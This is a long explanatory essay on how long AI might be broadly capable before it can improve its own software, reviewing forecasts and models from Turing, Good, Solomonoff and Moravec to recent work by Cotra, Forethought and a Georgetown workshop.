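# How long AI might stay broadly capable without being able to improve its own software

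## What the period is and what its length depends on

So far, people have done most of the work of improving artificial intelligence (AI). They write the code, choose the experiments, run the training and judge the results, though AI systems have lately taken on part of this work. Everyday competence is the ability to do the range of ordinary mental and physical tasks that an average adult can do without specialist training, such as sorting out a wrong bill or cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A self-programming AI is one that can do all the work of improving its own software, or building a better successor, without people. The intermediate period is the time between the first AI with everyday competence and the first self-programming AI.

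Forecasts of the period's length range from almost nothing to decades. If it were long, machines could do much of the world's ordinary work while AI progress still depended on human researchers. If there were no such period, broadly capable machines would arrive at the same time as machines that can improve their own software, or later. An intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces even better AI, could then begin before people had any experience of living with broadly capable machines.

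### Where it starts and where it stops

The period has no sharp start or end. In a 2016 study of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser showed that a definition of human-level AI depends on several adjustable thresholds. He defined it as a machine that matches the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He noted that someone who cared mostly about jobs might prefer 70% of occupations, twelve months and human cost. Everyday competence is a lower bar because it leaves out specialist skill, but defining it still means choosing how many tasks the AI must do, how well and at what cost.

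Tests do not settle it either. GDPval is a collection of realistic job tasks that OpenAI put together with hundreds of experts. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it while AI's effects on the economy stayed muted. In *Self-sufficient AI*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) called the argument over whether human-level AI already exists unproductive and proposed a different milestone, a population of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. That milestone is much clearer, but it requires far more than everyday competence.

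For the other end of the period, Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, offers a thought experiment in which all the people are removed from AI research. At "adequacy", the AIs would struggle on their own, but progress would not stop entirely. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the people. At "supremacy", progress would speed up without the people, much as a chess computer today would play better without a human adviser. Cotra sets full automation somewhat above parity, at the point where the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%.

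Under a literal reading of "can do all the work without people", AI meets the test at adequacy. People probably won't notice when this happens, because no company would hand its research to agents that can barely do it. Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years and would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached it. She expected parity about two years after adequacy, and supremacy within a year of parity. So the choice of test alone can move the end of the period by about three years.

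### Three grades of self-programming

People use "self-programming" and "self-improvement" for things that differ enormously in difficulty.

The easiest grade of self-improvement is learning a new task without anyone rewriting the program. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, recounts that Alan Turing had this in mind in 1950 when he proposed a "child machine", a fairly simple program that people would then educate. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology, responded to a recent proposal to rank AI systems by their capacity for self-improvement by pointing out that machines that get better through feedback are old (UA.News, *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*). Even this grade has been incomplete in practice. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging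 Technology, observed that current systems could draw only on their training data and whatever a user supplied for the task. They had no way to build up skills over time, as a new employee does.

Writing AI code under human direction is harder. A person decides what to try, the AI writes and debugs the program, and the person judges the result. One company employee at the workshop described using AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. This is partial automation, in which AI does some of the tasks of AI research and people do the rest.

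The intermediate period ends only when AI does all of AI research without people. Toner and colleagues divide that work into four levels. The lowest is engineering, such as coding, debugging and running computer clusters. The second is conducting experiments, and the third is ideation, which means deciding which experiments are worth proposing and what their results mean. The highest is strategy and leadership, which means setting a direction and steering a whole research campaign. They knew of no benchmarks for the upper two levels, so an outside observer could watch AI master the lower two and learn rather little about when the period will end.

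By November 2026 AI had reached the second of these grades but not the third. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, found that AI was speeding up AI development at the company Anthropic but could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, which obscures this difference. When the phrase is used that broadly, an announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun doesn't rule out the intermediate period lasting years more.

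Even the hardest grade does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Hall points out that a mind able to build its equal may not be able to build a better one, let alone keep doing so without limit.

### Not a date, and not quite takeoff

The length of the period is a separate question from the date of human-level AI. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2100 and self-programming AI a week later, or human-level AI next year and self-programming AI thirty years after that. Evidence that changes the estimate of one date often changes the other by about the same amount, so the expected length of the period stays the same.

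Takeoff is more closely related to the intermediate period. As Nick Bostrom used the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, it runs from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level, so it starts near the beginning of that period and continues past its end. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sketches a "fast takeoff" view in which explosive progress begins only once AI fully automates AI research, and then lasts months. Someone could hold that view and still expect a decade beforehand in which AI is broadly capable but can't improve its own software.

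Cotra also notes that people who expect human-level AI within a year or two tend to mean a milder version of it, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do. Similarly, a forecaster who lowers the bar for everyday competence gets a longer intermediate period without changing any beliefs about the world.

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson deliberately chose a different starting point. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can automate 100%. His estimate was longer when he counted the tasks of AI research instead. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, gives the AI research version about a 10% chance of taking less than a year, 30% of less than three years and 70% of less than ten. This span still differs from the intermediate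 period, because AI can do a fifth of AI research without having everyday competence.

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* has a similar name but describes a stage that begins roughly where the intermediate period ends. In that stage, AI modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks, including the design of better AI. The author expected it to last years "if not decades".

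### Distance divided by speed

In the simplest account, the length of the period is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the AI progress needed to get from everyday competence to self-programming, measured in the years human researchers would take to make it on their own. The speed is the number of those years the field covers in one calendar year. If AI gives no help, the speed is 1 and the period lasts as long as the distance.

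If AI does help, the speed changes along the way, and the length is the sum of the times that all the small steps take. Each step takes its own distance divided by the speed at that point. (Forethought's mathematics rests on the same sum: the time to reach any level of capability is the integral of one over the rate of growth.)

Take an example, purely as an illustration. Let the distance D be 10 years of progress at the human pace. Let the speed rise in line with the distance covered, from 1 at the start to 1 + k at the end, so that after covering x the speed is 1 + kx/D. Adding up the steps gives

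length = D · ln(1 + k) / k

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| k | Speed at the end | First half of the distance | Second half | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 | 2 | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 9 | 10 | 1.9 years | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |

If AI makes the field ten times faster by the end, the period shrinks to about a quarter of its length rather than a tenth, because AI helps only modestly while the field covers the early part of the distance. The timing of the help matters as much as its eventual size. If the speed stays at 1 until the field has covered 80% of the distance and then jumps to 10, the period lasts 8.2 years. If the speed jumps to 10 on the first day, the period lasts one year.

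The formula also assumes that every gain feeds back instantly. In reality, a better model has to exist before it can help build the next one. Forethought stresses this "generation time", the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes, which for AI could be months or years. Generation time sets a minimum length for the period. If the ten years of progress need five successive models, and each takes at least six months to produce, the period lasts at least two and a half years. With k = 99, the formula alone would give less than six months.

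The distance to full automation may also grow. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop thought that automation would keep uncovering new kinds of work that only people could do, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie". The field could then move very fast without getting any closer to full automation.

### The order can reverse

All of this assumes that everyday competence comes first, but the definitions don't fix the order. If self-programming AI arrives first, there is no intermediate period. The assumption was natural when programming looked like a rare expert skill. Hall predicted in 2007 that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", and that only a community of AIs at the level of research scientists would have scope for unlimited self-improvement.

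Each of the two milestones requires several abilities, and the last to arrive sets its date. For everyday competence, that may well be a physical ability, since a machine that handles every errand on a computer but cannot clear a table does not qualify. Cotra's forecast on Planned Obsolescence reverses the order of the milestones. AI research is automated first, and the resulting AIs then pick up the skills to operate robots and to do the mining and manufacturing behind their own hardware. Toner and colleagues likewise think it conceivable that companies could fully automate AI research and still lack the data to make their systems useful elsewhere. By 2026 AI could often complete very large software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. That falls well short of self-programming, but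 it is not what we would expect to see if AI were learning to do the work of secretaries and truck drivers before it learned to program.

The length of the period therefore depends heavily on whether the definition of everyday competence includes physical tasks. If it doesn't, machines will reach everyday competence earlier, perhaps early enough for an intermediate period in which they can do office work but still need human researchers. The same history may contain no such period if physical tasks are included. Muehlhauser made the general point in 2016 that by the time a machine meets the last item on any list of human abilities, it will be far above human level on most of the others. AI should therefore pass such milestones quickly unless the skills for self-improvement happen to come last.

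### What else moves the length

If the order holds, people disagree first about the size of the gap. Toner and colleagues list three broad abilities that highly automated AI research probably requires: finishing tasks that take a person months, handling messy tasks with unspecified goals, and learning new facts and skills while working. Ordinary adults do the last two every day, so an AI with full everyday competence would already have them. That is a decent reason to expect a short gap. But most adults could not choose a promising research direction even if they had years to try, and it is unclear how much of that skill an AI would gain along with the other abilities.

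In the example, k represents help from AI, and computing power limits that help. Second Thoughts grants that a cleverer researcher gets more out of each training experiment, but the experiment still needs hardware and time. AI's competence at everyday work could even worsen the shortage of computing power, because researchers can't use the chips that are running AI clerks for hire.

Investment would tend to shorten the period. Muehlhauser cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that once a technology leaves the laboratory and starts to make money, small improvements become worth large sums and investment follows. Machines that can do ordinary jobs cheaply would have that effect on a very large scale. But machines that cost 10,000 times a worker's wage would also satisfy Muehlhauser's definition, and they would earn next to nothing, so the period could begin years before the investment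 arrives.

Deliberate choices can also affect the period's length. Forethought lists restrictions that laws, industry practice or a company's own policy could impose, including monthly speed limits on capability, enforced pauses at set levels and bans on certain approaches. Competition works against all of them, and Toner and colleagues expect it to drive developers to automate as fast as they can. A pause that stops anyone from building self-programming AI lengthens the intermediate period by as long as the pause holds. Keeping people in charge of a system that no longer needs them does not lengthen it, because self-programming AI is defined by what a system *can* do.

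## Early forecasts that put self-improvement first, 1950–1985

Most early writers on human-level machines expected self-improvement to come soon, either as the way to build such a machine or almost immediately after one existed. They left little room for a period in which AI would be broadly capable but unable to improve its own software.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could play the imitation game, his test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that it would need to store no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people might write the whole program in fifty years if they discarded nothing, so a faster method seemed desirable to him.

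Turing's quicker method was to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that programmers could easily imitate it, and he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The slower method, with sixty people programming for fifty years, would take 3,000 years of labour. Hall estimated that raising the child machine would take less than 1% of that.

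In this plan the ability to learn has to come before adult competence, because learning produces that competence. But Turing left the redesign of the machine to people. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another design and judge whether it was better or worse. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it. A child machine that acquired ordinary adult abilities would still not be doing the experimenter's job. Turing's plan is therefore compatible with an intermediate period in which AI is broadly capable but can't improve its own software, though he didn't discuss one.

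Turing compared what runaway thinking might look like to a chain reaction in an atomic pile. When a neutron enters a pile below a critical size, the disturbance dies away, but in a larger pile it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them prompts, on average, less than one idea in reply. A small proportion were supercritical and could turn one idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could do the same. He offered the comparison to encourage belief and said it wasn't a convincing argument. Taken at face value, it implies that a machine as able as the average person would not start runaway thinking.

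Five years later, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten people to study how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself. On that view, a machine that couldn't do so was not yet fully intelligent, which more or less rules out by definition a period of broadly capable AI without self-improvement. Much as Turing had, they said the major obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, rather than a shortage of machine capacity.

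### Good's very short transition

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good came close to forecasting the length of the intermediate period. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He guessed that if anyone managed to build a really useful artificial brain within a century, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a date between about 1972 and 1989.

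Good expected "only a very short transition period", in which the world would go from no really capable machines to large numbers of superb ones. He thought a mechanical brain probably wouldn't be really useful until it was near the critical size. If usefulness and runaway improvement begin at about the same size, people would have almost no time with machines that are useful but can't improve themselves. Good valued the work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

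That work did prove useful well below any critical size. One of the first commercial successes was R1, an expert system, which is a program built from the knowledge of specialists in a narrow field. R1 helped configure orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes in his study of past AI forecasts. R1 was nowhere near everyday competence, but it was commercially valuable while people still did all the programming.

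Good returned to the subject in 1962, in a passage that Muehlhauser also reprints. He thought the main problem was perhaps building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected one with the latent intelligence of a human baby to cost many times more. But after that, he thought "a further small percentage increase in cost" would be enough for a baby Newton, which people could educate and then ask to design a better machine.

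Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the source of his best-known argument, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument starts from a machine far above the human range, whereas the intermediate period begins at the level of an ordinary adult.

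Good relied on a guess about cost to get from a machine with ordinary human abilities to an ultraintelligent one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no calculation for the factor of two, and three years earlier he had put the step from an ordinary baby to a Newton at a few per cent. Both figures rest on the assumption that spending more on the same kind of machine buys more intelligence. If ultraintelligence instead required a new idea, doubling the budget might achieve very little.

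Good expected a useful stage of partial automation before machines reached human-level abilities or ultraintelligence. People and machines would work very closely together during this stage. In chess, for example, the machine would supply fast, accurate routine calculation and the person would supply imagination. He thought such partnerships might be impressive enough by 1980 to attract large grants.

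He changed his predicted dates much more than his view of the gap. In 1962 he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century, and by 1970 he was predicting about 1994, give or take ten years.

### The forecast attributed to Minsky

The most quoted early forecast of a short gap appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970. Reporter Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, an organiser of the Dartmouth project, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself at fantastic speed, reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

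Minsky probably didn't say this. Muehlhauser found two histories of AI that say Minsky denied the quotation soon after it appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky called it made up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could cross crevices on the Moon. If Minsky did say it, it is a remarkably clear forecast of the intermediate period, which starts very close to everyday competence, including physical tasks, and lasts months.

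Darrach wrote that other researchers thought fifteen years more likely than three to eight, but agreed that the machine would be built. Darrach is also the only source for that claim. Minsky's undisputed statements are vaguer. He said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. He didn't say in either statement how soon self-improvement would follow ordinary competence. The *Life* article is decent evidence that the idea of a gap of months was circulating by 1970, but it is a poor guide to what Minsky believed.

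Some of his contemporaries expected people to stay involved for longer. Herbert Simon, another AI pioneer, predicted in 1960 that machines would be technically capable of any human work within twenty years. But he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical surroundings, face-to-face services and some problem solving, and to spend more of their time maintaining the system that did the work. Also in 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider predicted a period in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He estimated that it would last about fifteen years, but said it might be ten or 500.

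In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. The published results include no estimate of how long self-improvement would take after that.

### Two programs that could not improve themselves

By then researchers had already tried to build self-improving programs. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, looked for an operation that would reduce it, and then repeated the process. If the goal was to solve an equation for *x*, for example, the difference might be an *x* on the wrong side, and the operation would be to subtract it from both sides.

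The method was general, but a person had to supply the knowledge for each new subject, including which differences mattered and which operations reduced them. In *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver*, Newell and Simon (1959) considered how the program might learn. Solomonoff (1985) wrote in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that their attempts to get it to improve its own methods failed.

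The likely reason is that self-improvement was the subject for which nobody could supply the knowledge. The program would have needed a list of how a poor problem solver differs from a good one, and operations to remove each difference. Anyone who could write that list would already know how to build the better program. Hall observed a similar division among early attempts at general AI. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and the general programs "learned" only when someone programmed them.

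Douglas Lenat got further with Eurisko, a program that worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding where to search. He wanted it to discover new heuristics as well as new results. Solomonoff reported that it had succeeded in several problem areas but that Lenat could not get it to devise good heuristics for itself. Lenat was still optimistic about this in 1985.

Hall judged that Eurisko and AM, an earlier program of Lenat's, came closer than any others to the kind of learning that researchers wanted. Both worked well at first and then stopped making progress. He attributed this to the growth of the space they had to search, since each concept such a program finds can be used to build more. For example, a program that combines concepts in pairs has 4,950 pairs to try with 100 concepts and nearly half a million with 1,000. To keep finding concepts, it needs much better rules about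 where to look, which Eurisko couldn't produce. These rules, called heuristics, are also slow to test, because the program has to use one on many problems before its value is clear.

A third line of work aimed at programs that write other programs. Hall recalled that automatic programming was a strong subfield of AI until about 1980 and then almost disappeared. The computer scientist Lou Steinberg explained to him that a useful specification has to be much simpler than the program it describes, and that understanding such a specification can require any amount of knowledge about the real world. A request for a payroll program, for example, leaves out most of what everyone knows about jobs and wages. If Steinberg was right, a machine would need a good part of everyday competence before it could program well, the opposite of the order most early forecasters had in mind. Hall later used these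 failures to argue for a long intermediate period.

### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, knew about both failures when he published his forecast in 1985. He still predicted that self-improvement would come before human-level problem solving. He described seven milestones, the first of which had already happened.

| Milestone | What it is | When he expected it |
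|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer project | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more probably 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | With D, perhaps as little as 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | With C, perhaps as little as 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for | A few years after C and D |
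| F | Machines with roughly the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | Machines with many times that capacity | About 11 years from the point when hardware to match the community costs $100 million |

With the more probable range for B, and three years for "a few", milestone E falls between 1995 and 2023.

Milestone C is weaker than self-programming AI because it only requires a machine to contribute usefully to its own improvement, and people could still be doing most of the work. But it comes before human-level ability, so the machine helps to bring that ability about. Solomonoff's list doesn't include everyday competence, or any stage at which machines could do ordinary jobs but not research. He wanted the first machines at milestone E to specialise in mathematics and science, particularly computer science.

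Even so, his timetable includes a delay of about a decade after the first human-level machine. That machine would add only one researcher to a community he put at several thousand people, and he thought matching the community would take ten thousand copies. He expected building them to take about ten years because they would be too expensive at first. Copying what one machine had learned into another would cost very little, but each copy would need its own hardware, and the cost of that hardware halved only every four years or so. During that decade, a machine could do a computer scientist's job, but human computer scientists would still do most of the research.

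### The equations behind milestone G

For the last step Solomonoff wrote down a small mathematical model of an intelligence explosion. It has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here t is time in years, c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both c and x start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1 and prices stay constant, a year's spending buys machines equal to the whole human community. A is the rate at which a community of size 1 increases x. Solomonoff chose A = (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733, so that x doubles every four years if c stays at 1.

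In the first equation, the community grows at the rate at which money buys researchers. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, so each process speeds up the other.

To combine them, write the second equation as dx/dt = Acx. Multiplying the first by 2c gives d(c²)/dt = 2Rcx, which equals (2R/A) · dx/dt. Both c and x start at 1, so c² − 1 = (2R/A)(x − 1). Solving this for Rx, which is the same thing as dc/dt, gives

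dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, its growth rate is roughly proportional to c squared, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite total, so c reaches infinity on a definite date. Solomonoff's figures are slightly higher than the exact solution of his equation.

| R | Spending per year, if matching the community costs $100 million | Solomonoff's time to infinity | Exact solution |
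|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 4.62 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.1 | $10 million | 11.11 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.01 | $1 million | 21.51 years | 21.4 years |

Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times longer, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

Solomonoff used the middle row. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand machines would cost $100 billion. If that cost kept halving, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025, and spending $10 million a year from then on gives R = 0.1. He knew that an infinity usually means the equations have broken down, so he predicted only that the community would become at least 100 times larger within the 11 years, and called that milestone G.

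### Hardware as the only brake

In these equations the research community grows only when someone buys more hardware. The software never improves and never limits progress. This is odd in a forecast that calls the general theory of problem solving "the most critical bottleneck" and gives self-improvement its own milestone. The calculation ignores both after milestone E. Better software would make the explosion faster than Solomonoff calculated. But if software were still the main obstacle, as Turing and the Dartmouth proposal had said it was, ten thousand copies of a mediocre researcher might all get stuck on the same problems.

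The model also sets no limit on how fast hardware can improve. With R = 0.1, the community doubles in 5.3 years, reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9. By then a dollar has to buy about 8,700 times as much computing power as at the start. That is 13 doublings, which would have taken 52 years at the old pace, and about half of them have to happen in the final year. During that year, engineers would need to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers every couple of months. Solomonoff noted that past progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that his confidence in undiscovered ones was a matter of faith.

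But Solomonoff's four-year halving time may have been too cautious. He had allowed forty years for a thousandfold improvement in computing, whereas Hall, in 2007, interpreted the usual trend as a thousandfold improvement in ten. At Hall's pace, the middle row of the table reaches infinity in about 4.2 years.

### Progress in proportion to researchers

In the second equation, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which computing improves. Solomonoff gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with his own figures. The number of people working on computers grew enormously between the vacuum-tube era and 1985. If the equation were right, the halving time should have shrunk, but he treated a steady four years as normal.

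His model would still reach infinity in a finite time if doubling the researchers made progress only 41% faster because they duplicated each other's work, but the wait at R = 0.1 would rise from 11 years to about 18. It would not reach infinity in a finite time if discoveries got harder quickly enough. Suppose that each doubling of computing power per dollar takes twice as much research as the last one. The second equation then becomes d(ln x)/dt = Ac/x, growth is only exponential, and after 11 years the community is not quite four times its original size. The increasing difficulty of discoveries is central to modern growth models.

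After correcting the paper, Solomonoff added two doubts about his estimates. He might have underestimated the cost of a brain's worth of hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, which at his rate of improvement would delay the predicted developments by 6 to 13 years. But he also suspected that he had overestimated the number of machines needed, by at least as much. Human scientists communicate slowly, mostly in words, while the parts of one large machine could share all their information. He therefore expected a machine with *n* times the capacity to be much more than *n* times as productive. He had no data for either correction, and he thought they would partly cancel.

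Solomonoff also mentioned a route to broad ability that skipped most of his milestones. Engineers might get something superficially like milestone E, without any general theory, by putting many expert systems into one very big, very fast computer. Japan's fifth-generation computer project was attempting this at the time. He thought it would run into serious limits if, as many people suspected, unconscious thought works differently from the conscious reasoning that expert systems imitate. Even if it had worked, each of the machine's skills would have come from human programmers, and the machine would have had no obvious way to write new ones itself.

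## The case for a long phase of capable machines that cannot program themselves, 1988–2009

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and J. Storrs Hall gave the two fullest early descriptions of a long phase in which machines do ordinary work while people still program them. Moravec expected the first broadly useful machines to clean bathrooms, whereas Solomonoff wanted the first human-level machines to specialise in mathematics and computer science.

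### Moravec's four generations of robots

Moravec opened his 1988 book *Mind Children* by predicting that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. He thought it would take that long because seeing and moving are much harder for machines than reasoning. By 1965 programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as a college freshman. But when researchers attached cameras and robot arms to computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

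In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, whereas people have reasoned abstractly for perhaps less than 100,000 years and are still bad at it. He estimated that an average computer of the time was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense.

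He therefore expected robots to develop in roughly the order that animals did. The dates below come from his 1991 essay, and the computing power figures, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), come from the 2008 version of his Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots*.

| Generation | Dates | Computing power | Comparable animal | How it gets new skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 20,000 MIPS | Lizard | People write a program for each task |
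| Second | 2010–2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Reward and punishment adjust its choices |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | It rehearses tasks in a simulation |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | It reasons and generalises |

Moravec explained the generations with a robot that makes beef Stroganoff. If a first-generation robot bangs its elbow on a cabinet while chopping the beef, it will go on banging it until the owner finds it another place to work or gets a fix from the software company. A second-generation robot has several options at each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and each option has a number for how desirable it is. A collision lowers the numbers for the options the robot has just used, so it gradually switches hands, but people still write all the options.

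Moravec's third-generation robot would practise in a simulated kitchen first, and he thought it might invent some of its own programs. It would try out sequences of actions in the simulation while a simpler program scored how close each one came to finishing the task. The robot would be learning a new task, which is the easiest grade of self-improvement, but it wouldn't redesign the software that does the learning. Building the simulator would take thousands of human programmers.

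Companies would make the fourth generation by adding a reasoning program to a third-generation robot. Moravec expected ordinary AI research to have made such programs "quite superhuman" by then. From about 2050, machines could run companies and do research without people. *Mind Children* (excerpt reprinted at organism.earth) describes future machines that handle their own "maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help".

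### Computing power as the clock

Moravec got his dates by estimating how much computing power a brain is worth and then asking when that much would be cheap. He used the retina for the conversion because researchers understand it unusually well. It detects edges and motion in about a million small patches of an image, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

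1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuits. That gives 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million.

Moravec twice raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled starting in the 1970s with a million MIPS, which he got by counting switching operations in the brain. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got ten million. He later scaled by volume and got a hundred million. The target date barely moved because computers were getting cheaper faster than he had expected. In the 1980s he predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach his target by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s that a $1,000 computer would reach the new, higher target by about 2030.

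The length of this phase follows from the same reasoning. In 1991 Moravec thought that a first-generation robot needed 1,000 MIPS and a human-level one ten million. That is a 10,000-fold increase, or just over 13 doublings. Computing had improved a thousandfold every twenty years, so it doubled about every two years. At that rate, the increase would take about 27 years, close to the thirty years between his first and fourth generations. If computing power at a given price doubled every year, as it did in the 1990s, the same increase would take only 13 years.

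Moravec changed his dates but kept a gap of about thirty years between the first universal robots and machines that could match humans. In *Robots*, a talk from the early 2000s, he expected the first universal robots in 2020 and the automation of every human task by mid-century. In 2008 he expected the first universal robots in 2010 and human-level robots by 2040.

All this assumes that computing power determines how fast AI progresses. The economist Robin Hanson questioned that assumption in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that many AI researchers had deliberately chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knows, and faster computers might not help much with those. Moravec replied that everyday intuition requires enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge, but that computing power was the constraint at the time.

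Moravec then offered a small model. A thousand researchers start with 100-MIPS computers, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. They reach it in year 20. If their employer fires all but ten of them and spends the savings on supercomputers, the hardware is powerful enough in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model lacked its most important part, a formula for how quickly a given number of researchers with a given amount of computing power make successful discoveries. Without that formula, Moravec's dates only estimate when the hardware will be powerful enough.

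Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the commentary, doubted that the retina was typical of the brain. He used the connections in the cortex to make a rough estimate of ten billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. If Moravec was right about the computing power simple robots need and wrong only about the human brain, Sandberg's estimate would lengthen the phase by between six and seven doublings of computing power, or about 13 years at two years per doubling.

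The first generation of robots was an early test of Moravec's forecast, and the forecast did poorly. By 2008 an ordinary home computer had ten times the power he had thought sufficient for such a robot in 1991. Yet only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work worldwide, and most of those in the largest class followed wires buried in the floor. Moravec had raised his estimate of the power a first-generation robot needed to 5,000 MIPS in the 1999 version of *Rise of the Robots* and to 20,000 MIPS in the 2008 version. Both versions gave 2010 as the likely date.

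Reliability was part of the problem. Customers wanted at least six months without a serious problem, and they returned robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Moravec had said that if he was wrong about hardware, robots would still lack some skill even after they had enough computing power for it. The twentyfold rise in the computing power required for a robot lizard is at least a hint that this was happening.

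### How long the period is on Moravec's dates

The intermediate period is probably shorter than the thirty years between the first robot that can run a program for almost any simple chore and a robot with human abilities. First-generation robots can handle only the situations their programmers thought of, so they lack everyday competence. The second generation has the same problem to a lesser degree. The third generation might count as having it on a generous reading, but only the fourth clearly does.

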